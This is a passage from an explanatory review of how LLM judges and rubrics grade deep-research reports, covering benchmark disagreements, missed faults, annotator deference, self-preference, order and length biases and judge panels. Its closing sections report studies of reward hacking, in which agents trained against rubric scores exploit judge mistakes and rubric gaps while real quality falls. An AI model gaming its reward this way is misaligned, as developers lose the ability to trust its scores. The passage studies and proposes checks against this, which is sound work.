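| GPT-5.4 | 32.0% | 38.0% | 34.8% | 55.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12.5% | 32.5% | 23.2% | 56.9% |

When the judge scored separate dimensions, judging passages instead of whole reports raised the success rate by 6 to 24 points. Scoring dimensions instead of giving one overall score raised it by 4 to 25 points for whole reports and 8 to 34 points for passages. A fault takes up much more of a passage than of a report, and a list of dimensions prompts the judge to consider factual accuracy as well as qualities such as relevance.

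Part of the gain from scoring several dimensions is probably arithmetic, as it was in DEER's validation. Averaging several scores produces fewer ties than a single whole-number score, even if the judge notices no more faults.

The gain from scoring passages would also be smaller in practice. In the test, the judge is given the edited passage. A developer grading a new report doesn't know where the faults are, so the judge would have to score every passage. In a report with 40 passages, random variation in the other 39 scores could easily hide a lower score for the faulty one.

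GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro caught off-topic content better when they read the whole report. The passage about teaching software in Ethiopia, for example, makes sense on its own but doesn't belong in a report about institutions. Reading the whole record of an agent's reasoning also worked better for catching shallow reflection, where the agent sums up its results without noticing what is missing. Judging passages separately worked better for missing evidence, poor expression and incomplete coverage, so a thorough evaluation would need both methods.

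### Why the two results differ

Four models took part in both studies, which rules out the simplest explanation, that REFLECT used worse judges.

| Judge | RuVerBench, research items | REFLECT, whole reports |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.7 | 32.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7 | 35.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4 | 38.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 88.9 | 46.5 |

These four models rank in exactly opposite orders on the two benchmarks. This makes it unlikely that both benchmarks measure one general ability to judge reports. But four models are too few to prove that the skills conflict, and some of the gaps are small.

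One difference is that Peng and colleagues removed items that were ambiguous, subjective or impossible to check, such as a requirement for the "most up-to-date" information when nothing fixed the date. This made the task only slightly easier. They removed about 6% of the items for being ambiguous or unverifiable, and if Gemini had guessed on those, its score would have fallen from 94.7 to about 92 (0.94 × 94.7 + 0.06 × 50).

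The scoring rule matters more. REFLECT counts a tie as a failure, so a judge that scores at random would succeed on less than 50% of pairs. If it gave each report a random whole number from 1 to 10, it would tie 10% of pairs and succeed on 45%. A judge that never noticed the faults and gave both versions the same score would succeed on none. Ties must have been very common for at least some judges, because Gemini 2.0 Flash succeeded on 4.5% of pairs and probably didn't prefer the damaged report on most of the others.

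The winning success rate of 47.5% could therefore mean very different things. If the judge preferred the damaged version on 5% of pairs and gave equal scores on the rest, it would be insensitive but right on about 90% of the pairs it scored differently. If it preferred the damaged version on 47.5% of pairs, its scores would be worthless for telling the two versions apart.

The biggest difference is probably what the judge is told in advance. An item in RuVerBench specifies what to check, so the judge only has to find the relevant passage and compare it with the item. In REFLECT, the judge is given a few broad dimensions and has to find the fault among thousands of words, then decide whether the fault is serious enough to change a score.

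### A fault that no item covers

A judge can mark every rubric item correctly and still miss a fault. Suppose the report on electric buses correctly says that the depot's power supply can charge 8 buses at once, and the damaged copy changes the 8 to 18. A council that trusted the copy might order 20 buses and find that only 8 can charge at once. The judge grades both versions on five items.

| Rubric item | Sound report | Damaged report |
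|---|---|---|
| Compares costs over the whole life of the buses | Satisfied | Satisfied |
| Estimates the range lost in winter | Satisfied | Satisfied |
| Includes the cost of depot chargers | Satisfied | Satisfied |
| Describes a town of similar size that has switched | Satisfied | Satisfied |
| Covers the disposal of the diesel buses | Not satisfied | Not satisfied |

All ten verdicts are right, so the judge's balanced accuracy is 100%. But both reports score 80%, so the judge fails under REFLECT's rule. A better judge wouldn't help, because there are no wrong verdicts to correct. An item such as "States that the depot can charge eight buses at once" would catch the fault, but only if the rubric's writer had thought to include it.

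The same reasoning shows how a very accurate judge can get a result like REFLECT's. Suppose someone plants 100 different faults in a report, one at a time, and the rubric has an item for 50 of them. To catch one of those 50, the judge must pass the item for the sound version and fail it for the damaged one. If it is right 94.7% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets both verdicts right about 90% of the time (0.947²), so it catches about 45 of the 50. If its other verdicts are the same for both versions, the 50 faults that no item covers produce ties, and the judge succeeds on about 45% of the 100 pairs of sound and damaged reports.

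REFLECT's dimensions are broader than these items. Its factual accuracy dimension covers wrong numbers in principle, but a judge without information about the depot has no basis for flagging the figure of 18.

### Evidence from medical answers

In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) planted errors, such as a wrong dose or an invented study, in medical answers, which are shorter than research reports. They planted one error at a time, without looking at the rubric. A judge then scored the original and altered answers with the rubrics of HealthBench and two similar benchmarks. On all three, the most common result was a tie.

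Paired AUROC is the share of pairs where the sound answer scores higher plus half the share of ties, so chance is 0.5 however many ties there are. The score was 0.599 on HealthBench and close to 0.5 on HealthBench Professional, which has about 2 criteria per question compared with 11 on HealthBench. When the team repeated part of the HealthBench test with Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5.2 as judges, ties were still the most common result.

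Twelve clinical reviewers assessed a sample of the errors, and in 80% of their reviews they said the error could change a diagnosis or treatment. The rubrics were particularly bad at catching wrong doses and thresholds, which clearly could. A rubric writer can anticipate that an answer might fail to send a patient to hospital, but can't write an item for every number an answer might get wrong.

In another experiment, Farrow and colleagues measured what specific items contribute. They scored 490 pairs of correct and false medical answers with detailed rubrics, in which 79% of the items concerned particular facts. On the pairs with the most subtle errors, paired AUROC was 0.792, and 3.6% of pairs tied. Without the factual items, ties rose to 39% and AUROC fell to 0.662.

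Those last two figures imply that the judge chose the correct answer in about 47% of pairs and the false one in about 14%. Under REFLECT's rule it would score 47%, almost the same as GPT-5.3-Codex, even though it chose correct answers more than three times as often as false ones. REFLECT's judges may have split differently, but the example shows that a judge with real but limited ability can score below 50%.

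Checking claims against outside sources can catch some of the errors that rubrics miss. For 380 pairs with tied scores, Farrow and colleagues had a program split the answers into claims and search the web for evidence on each one. It flagged the planted error in about 78% of the pairs, but it also flagged claims in 55% of the original answers. Some of these may have been real errors, since nobody had verified the originals, but a user couldn't tell which without checking them. DEER's separate source check also targets errors that rubrics miss, and would have a good chance of catching the 18 if the report cited a source for it.

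Researchers can also plant faults and tell the judge what to check. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) describes a benchmark of 624 citations in long texts that contain deliberate factual errors and misleading citations. The judge decides whether each source is relevant and whether it supports the claim. People reviewed all 1,248 decisions, including 378 hard cases on which judges had disagreed. Of the hard cases, 263 concerned relevance and 115 concerned support, so telling the judge what to check helps less when the criterion is open to interpretation.

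### Annotators who see the judge's score

The design of a study can also make a judge look better than it is. In *A Tale of Two Graphs*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2026) built a deep research agent and evaluated it partly on DeepResearch Bench. To check the judge, they had five people with research experience read each of ten reports and its reference report. The five then saw the judge's score and reasoning for every criterion, 254 in all, and marked each score as reasonable or unreasonable.

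The annotators accepted 97.5% of the scores, and all five accepted the score on 225 of the 254 criteria. Shi and colleagues consider this strong evidence that the judge is reliable. But when experts graded DeepResearch Bench reports without seeing the judge's scores, the benchmark's grading method agreed with them on only 71 to 73% of report pairs. The two figures measure different things, and most of the gap probably arises because the annotators were asked whether they accepted a score, not what score they would give.

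Accepting a judge's score is much easier than arriving at the same score independently. Suppose a judge gives a report 7 for insight, with a plausible explanation. An annotator who would have given it 5 may well find 7 reasonable, and might also accept a 5 from another judge. Both judges could then have acceptance rates near 100% while disagreeing about which reports are better.

The annotators' agreement with one another is also weaker than it looks. Shi and colleagues report a Gwet's AC1 of 0.95. AC1 is a chance-corrected measure like kappa, but it stays high when nearly all the labels are the same. The annotators made only 32 rejections, spread over 29 criteria, so at least 26 of those criteria had a single objector. Fleiss' kappa, the version of kappa for several graders, would be between 0.02 and 0.07. Kappa is unstable with labels this lopsided, but the counts also show that the annotators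 hardly ever objected to the same score.

Seeing a model's answer can change people's judgments. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had 410 annotators assign themes to quotes from community conversations. Some saw labels suggested by a language model and adopted many of them. When the researchers used the resulting labels to evaluate the same model, its measured performance rose significantly. The suggestions generally made the annotators more confident, but no faster.

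Experts also agree with a model more often when they see its suggestions. In *The LLM Effect* (2024), expert annotators who worked alone agreed with a model's topic labels 43.9% of the time on average, compared with 71.5% when they saw its suggestions. Some of the increase may have come from good suggestions that the experts would otherwise have missed, but researchers who measure agreement only when suggestions are shown can't distinguish this from deference to the model.

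REFLECT's annotators were also told which fault to look for. They saw both versions of the report side by side, with the changes highlighted, and decided whether the fault was there. Their agreement was high (kappa 0.86). This was a sensible way to confirm that the edits had worked, but it doesn't show that someone reading only the damaged report would have noticed anything wrong.

RuVerBench's annotators did not see a judge's scores before giving their own, so its 94.7 is better evidence for a judge than the 97.5% from Shi and colleagues. The latter study would have been more informative if its annotators had scored the 254 criteria before seeing the judge's scores. This would have taken little extra time, because they were already reading the reports, and would have shown how often they changed their minds after seeing the judge's scores.

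## Biases, panels of judges and training against the rubric

Averaging a judge's scores over many reports reduces the effect of its random errors, but not of a consistent bias, such as giving every report by one agent an extra half point.

Some LLM judges give higher scores than others. In *OPOR-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of generated reports on public opinion, DeepSeek-V3 gave the reports an average score of 4.02, while GPT-4o gave the same reports 3.62. This difference has little effect on a ranking if one judge grades every agent, but it matters when different judges grade different agents. A bias that depends on who wrote the report, or on how the report looks, can change the ranking even with a single judge.

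### Judges grading their own work

To test whether judges favour their own answers, researchers need to know which answers are wrong. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) therefore began with rubric items that a program can check. Some were instructions such as "no commas", and others tested whether code gives the right output. Twelve models wrote answers and then graded their own and one another's.

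For each judge, they measured how often it wrongly passed items that an answer had failed, then divided the rate for the judge's own answers by its average rate for answers from unrelated models. A judge that passes 15% of its own failures and 10% of other models' failures has a ratio of 1.5. General leniency raises both rates, so it doesn't by itself produce a high ratio.

The last column of the table comes from HealthBench, where no program can check the medical rubric items. It shows how many points out of 100 a judge added to its own score, after adjusting for how generously it scored the other models.

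| Judge | Ratio on instructions | Ratio on code | Points added on HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.47 | 20.15 | 4.63 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1.30 | 5.97 | −1.05 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 1.78 | 1.52 |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.30 | 0.83 | 0.22 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.12 | 1.34 | −0.19 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.08 | 1.03 | −1.08 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 1.03 | 1.54 | 10.90 |

On code, six of the 12 judges were more than 1.5 times as likely to pass a failed item when the answer was their own. The evidence from the instructions is weaker. Nearly all the ratios were above 1, but only two were clearly above it. GPT-5's ratio was 1.47, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.48 to 2.53.

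GPT-5's ratio of 20 on code may have little to do with favouritism. One possible explanation is that a strong model's mistakes are often on hard problems, where any judge would struggle. But when Pombal and colleagues compared only answers that were about equally hard to grade, GPT-5's ratio still exceeded 7 in three of four difficulty groups. Another possible explanation is that a model that misunderstands a problem when it writes the code will probably misunderstand it again when it grades the code. Similarly, a model that wrongly believes cold weather hardly affects batteries could write this in a report on electric buses and then accept it when grading the report. The agent gets an undeserved advantage whether the judge favours its own work or repeats its own mistake.

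The shift of over 10 points on HealthBench comes from Gemma 3 4B, a very small model. Six other judges also overrated its answers, by 3 to 5 points, so only part of the shift is self-preference. GPT-5's bonus of more than 4 points is more worrying, since strong models often differ by less than that. Five of the 12 judges graded their own answers slightly more harshly than others'. However, the reference for these figures was a majority vote of five models, which partly includes any preference those five have for their own answers.

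Self-preference was much stronger when judges compared two answers directly than when they checked rubric items. On HealthBench, it was stronger for items that describe a fault and for items about communication than for items about accuracy.

Other studies disagree about how much LLM judges really favor their own work. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly preferred their own answers, even after controlling for length. But *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found no such preference when the models judged lists of story elements instead of prose. Ten models each picked 20 story elements from a list of 200, then graded all the selections without knowing which model had made them. Seven judges gave higher average scores to their own selections. But the difference was 0.003 points on a seven-point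 scale after the researchers accounted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, and left out two judges that gave nearly everything the same score.

Selections labelled "your own selection" scored about 0.4 points higher than those labelled "another language model", whether or not the label was true. Anyone grading research reports should therefore remove the names of the agents and their makers first. But the selections were lists of story elements, which have no writing style, so the experiment can't rule out that judges prefer prose like their own.

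Nearly all of this evidence comes from short answers, code and lists. For reports, *OPOR-Bench* found that the scores DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o gave their own work and each other's differed by less than 1% of the scale. Both models are old, and two judges are too few to show whether newer ones such as GPT-5.2, which grades its own reports in DEER, favor their own work.

### The order of the options

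A judge that picks a score from a list of described levels is answering a multiple-choice question, and may favour a particular place in the list. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, tested six open-weight models on chatbot answers, stories and news summaries. They presented the same five-level scale in ten orders, chosen so that each score appeared in each place twice. A judge that ignored the order would pick each place 20% of the time. The table shows the results for four of the judges on the news summaries.

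| Judge | Picked the first option | Picked the last option |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 27.8% | 16.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.3% | 21.1% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 18.4% | 22.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11.5% | 31.4% |

Some judges favour the first option in a list and others favour the last, so no single order suits every judge. Gemma favours the last option, which makes its grades generous when the list runs from worst to best and strict when it runs from best to worst.

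Averaging a judge's scores over all ten orders cancels the lean, but doesn't always bring the scores closer to human ones. Xu and colleagues compared this averaging with asking the same question ten times in the usual order. It clearly improved correlation with human ratings in 8 of 12 combinations of judge and dataset, by up to 0.08, mainly for the judges with the strongest lean. Random orders worked about as well as the balanced set. Where reordering helped, three orders gave about two thirds of the benefit and five gave about 85%.

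When Xu and colleagues changed the order of the score options, the top-ranked answer changed on 15 to 41% of prompts. Reducing the scale to two levels didn't help, as most judges favored certain positions more strongly with two or nine options than with three or five. Scores also shifted with the order of the criteria when one prompt covered several. DEER's prompt lists its score bands and seems to cover many items at once, so both effects could occur there, though they would apply to every report in the same way.

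The order in which a judge reads research reports can also affect its accuracy. In *DeepResearch RewardBench*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked models to rank two to four reports on the same task, and shuffling the reports changed accuracy by up to seven percentage points. Scoring each report separately avoids this problem, but without a rubric, judges that did so put pairs in the right order 25 percentage points less often on average than judges that compared the reports, because they gave so many reports an 80 or an 85. Comparing reports in both orders keeps most of the advantage over separate scoring but requires twice as many comparisons.

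### Length and formatting

Many studies have found that LLM judges prefer long answers. *Play Favorites* found that judges gave longer texts higher scores on every quality it measured. *MMReview* (2025), which had models review scientific papers, found that the models' scores rose with the length of the paper in a way that human reviewers' scores did not.

Most such research uses very short texts. Chen and colleagues list seven earlier benchmarks for testing judges, and the average answer is at most 446 tokens in all of them. The texts in their own benchmark, LongJudgeBench, are about twenty times that length.

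Han and colleagues found almost no correlation between the word counts of DEER's 800 reports and their average scores on the five judged dimensions. The same was true within most of the 50 tasks, so the overall result doesn't come from opposite biases cancelling out across tasks. This is good evidence that an agent can't raise those five scores much just by writing more. The comparison excluded DEER's two information dimensions, which award points for the number of supported claims and citations.

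The correlation between score and length is an imperfect test of bias, because longer reports may be better. Nagl (2026) notes in *SoK*, a review of how to grade legal answers, that human examiners also give longer answers higher grades. If the longer reports in a collection were mostly padded, a fair judge would give them lower scores, so a correlation of zero would hide a bias in their favour. A better test would be to add padding to a report without changing its content and see whether the score rises.

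Liu, Zhong and colleagues read 52 cases in which at least two of three judges had ranked research reports wrongly. They attributed four of the errors (7.7%) to judges mistaking length, tidy organisation or formatting for quality. In 33 cases (63.5%), the judges had based their decision on qualities that the task's rubric didn't cover. The judges also favoured reports with dense tables and figures, often without checking whether the numbers were correct or had a source.

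The 7.7% probably understates the effect of length, because the benchmark only compares reports whose lengths differ by at most 10%. LLM judges using each task's rubric produced the "right" rankings, and people with or studying for doctorates then removed the cases where they completely disagreed. Some of the 33 errors may therefore be differences of opinion between a judge with a rubric and one without. Removing web addresses from the reports barely changed the language models' accuracy, so long lists of links don't seem to affect their judgments.

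### When a panel of judges helps

Using several judges and taking the majority verdict helps if they make different mistakes. Suppose three judges each get 100 out of 1,000 yes-or-no items wrong. If their errors are independent, the majority verdict will be wrong on about 28 items, but if they all get the same 100 items wrong, it will be wrong on all 100.

| How the errors fall | Wrong majority verdicts per 1,000 |
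|---|---|
| Each judge errs independently | 28 |
| Half of each judge's errors are shared by all three | 58 |
| All errors are shared | 100 |

The first row uses the same formula as repeated votes by one judge. In the second row, all three judges misread the same 50 items. Each judge also makes 50 independent errors among the other 950 items, where the majority is wrong on about 8. Adding more judges could remove most of those 8 errors, but none of the 50 shared ones if the new judges misread the same items.

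A panel can be worse than its best member, even when the judges' errors are independent. If one judge is right 95% of the time and the other two are each right 80% of the time, the majority is right 94.4% of the time, because the weaker judges sometimes outvote the stronger one.

Averages of human grades show how much a panel can gain. Nagl describes a study from 1968 in which 17 American law professors graded the same essays without a scoring guide. One professor's grades had a reliability of 0.58, and the average of all 17 had a reliability of 0.96. This is what the standard formula for averaging independent errors predicts:

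17 × 0.58 / (1 + 16 × 0.58) = 0.96.

But if all 17 professors liked long essays, their average would favour them too.

In RuVerBench, the three leading judges seem to share more errors than chance would produce. Their errors overlapped by 16%, whereas independent errors would overlap by less than 10%, because the judges got only about 5 to 9% of the research items wrong. Most of their errors are still their own, which is encouraging for panels.

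Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, found far more shared errors. They compared three inexpensive language models with two "decision models", which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. The decision models were much cheaper and often about as accurate, and their different design might have led to different mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch tested this on the 84 wrong answers in which one decision model, Jev, was most confident. The language models gave the same wrong answer in 242 of 252 verdicts (96%), whereas independent errors would have produced about 50%. For the other decision model, Perplexity's Decider, the figure was 86.5%, against an expected 48%.

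The panel's median verdict was therefore not reliably more accurate than its best single judge in any version of the experiment. Having a decision model handle the easy cases and pass uncertain ones to an inexpensive language model saved money, but beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 percentage points.

Differences in the material explain much of the disagreement with RuVerBench. Rao and Callison-Burch chose those 84 errors from graded-scale ratings of short texts such as student essays and dialogues. Most of the judges scored these texts lower than people did, perhaps because the people followed conventions that the rubric didn't state. If so, the judges shared a standard that differed from the raters', and a vote can't correct that. Several human ratings existed for 72 of Jev's confident errors, and the raters disagreed with each other on 62 of them. RuVerBench uses yes-or-no items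 about research reports and leaves out the ambiguous ones, so more of the remaining errors are probably slips by individual judges.

A panel is therefore most useful for clear yes-or-no items and least useful for graded scores that depend on an unstated standard. When an LLM judge ranked literature reviews, it put human drafts near the bottom, while experts ranked them first. A panel of similar judges would probably repeat the mistake.

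Panels reduce self-preference, since usually only one member is grading its own work. When Pombal and colleagues combined the largest judges from five model families, accuracy stayed the same or rose and self-preference fell, but some remained. The quality of the members mattered more than their variety. Excluding each judge from grading its own reports would reduce self-preference further, but agents would then face different panels, some stricter than others. A simpler solution is to use judges from companies with no agent in the comparison.

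### Rubric scores as a training reward

Developers also use rubrics to train agents. In reinforcement learning, an agent writes several reports for the same request, a judge scores them, and training makes the agent more likely to write reports like the high-scoring ones. According to Meituan's LongCat team, OpenAI has described training its deep research agent partly on open-ended tasks graded with rubrics.

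A judge's mistakes matter much more in training than in ranking. A judge that wrongly passes 5% of rubric items may still rank existing agents well. But during training the agent produces thousands of reports, and training rewards the ones that benefit from the judge's mistakes along with the good ones. This can lead to score inflation, also called reward hacking, where the rubric score rises faster than the quality of the reports, or rises while quality falls.

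In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated two causes of reward hacking. They trained a small language model to answer medical and scientific questions, with either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B) applying the rubrics. Three leading models from different companies checked the results.

One cause is mistakes by the judge. At regular intervals, the researchers took the rubric items that the training judge had just begun to pass and measured the share that all three checking models rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, without rising.

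The other cause is gaps in the rubric, which a better judge can't fix. After a model was trained on medical questions with the stronger judge, the three checking models compared its answers with those of the original model. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without it. On seven-point scales, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

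The rubrics encouraged this imbalance. About 90% of their weight was on things an answer should contain, and less than 9% on correctness or things to avoid. It is easier to list the facts a good answer needs than all the ways it could go wrong. Rubrics for research reports can have the same weakness, though probably to a lesser degree. In DEER, 66 of the 101 items check for required content, and ResearchRubrics includes penalties for faults.

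*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found a similar pattern in medical consultations. Training raised coverage by five points but lowered the appropriateness of the answers by 28 points, to less than half its original level. Two judges from different model families compared pairs of answers without a rubric. One preferred the untrained model's answer in about two thirds of pairs, and the other in nearly all.

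A developer can watch for score inflation during training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) grades the same answers every 20 training steps with both the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family. If the training judge's scores keep rising and the stronger judge's don't, the agent is only learning to score well with the training judge. This check catches the training judge's mistakes but not gaps in the rubric, because both judges use the same rubric. To find those gaps, someone has to compare answers without it.

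### Rewards for report-writing agents

All three studies used answers much shorter than research reports, and the independent judges in the comparisons were other language models. The most relevant experiment on research reports is by Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*. They collected 5,651 pairs of reports, and three experts chose the better one in each pair. They then trained a model to write a rubric for each request, rewarding it when the rubric gave the higher score to the report most of the experts preferred.

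The table shows how often different rubrics matched the experts' choice on pairs set aside for testing. The last column gives the DeepResearch Bench score of an agent trained with those rubrics as its reward.

| Rubric | Matches the experts' choice | Agent's score after training |
|---|---|---|
| No rubric training | – | 41.8 |
| General rubric written by people | 48.8% | 42.9 |
| Rubrics written by GPT-5 | 60.8% | 43.4 |
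| Rubrics learned from expert choices | 65.7% | 49.3 |

The general rubric did no better than chance, partly because the researchers had kept only the two best reports for each request, which made the reports in each pair hard to rank. The learned rubrics matched the experts more often than GPT-5's did, and training with them gave a much larger gain. Lv and colleagues consider 65.7% agreement close to the practical limit, since two experts agree with each other on only 71.4% of pairs. The limit is probably higher, because the rubrics had to match the majority of three experts instead of a single expert.

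The results show that expert preferences can improve a rubric, but they don't show that experts would prefer the trained agent's reports. DeepResearch Bench also uses an LLM judge with rubrics written by a language model, so the agent could be learning to produce what LLM judges generally score highly. The main results don't include expert grades of the agent's reports before and after training. For the medical answers, a comparison without the rubric revealed the problem.

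DR Tulu, an openly published research agent, is trained with rubrics that change as the agent changes and finds new evidence. Changing the rubrics can give the agent less time to learn their gaps, and new items can cover faults that nobody expected at the start. In Lv and colleagues' comparison, DR Tulu scored 43.4 on DeepResearch Bench, below the 46.5 scored by OpenAI's agent. This comparison provides little evidence about whether changing rubrics prevent score inflation, because the two agents differ in far more than their rubrics and an LLM judge gave both scores.

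A convincing test of whether training against a rubric improves reports would have experts compare reports that the same agent wrote before and after training, without seeing the rubric or knowing which report was which. If the rubric score rose by 20% but experts preferred the new reports only half the time, the higher score would not reflect better reports.

Training against a rubric can also make earlier checks of a judge less applicable. DEER's judge agreed well with experts on 45 reports, but that result describes the kinds of reports agents were writing then. An agent trained on similar rubrics may satisfy the rubric items in ways those experts never saw, so experts would need to grade some of its reports before anyone relied on the earlier agreement figure.
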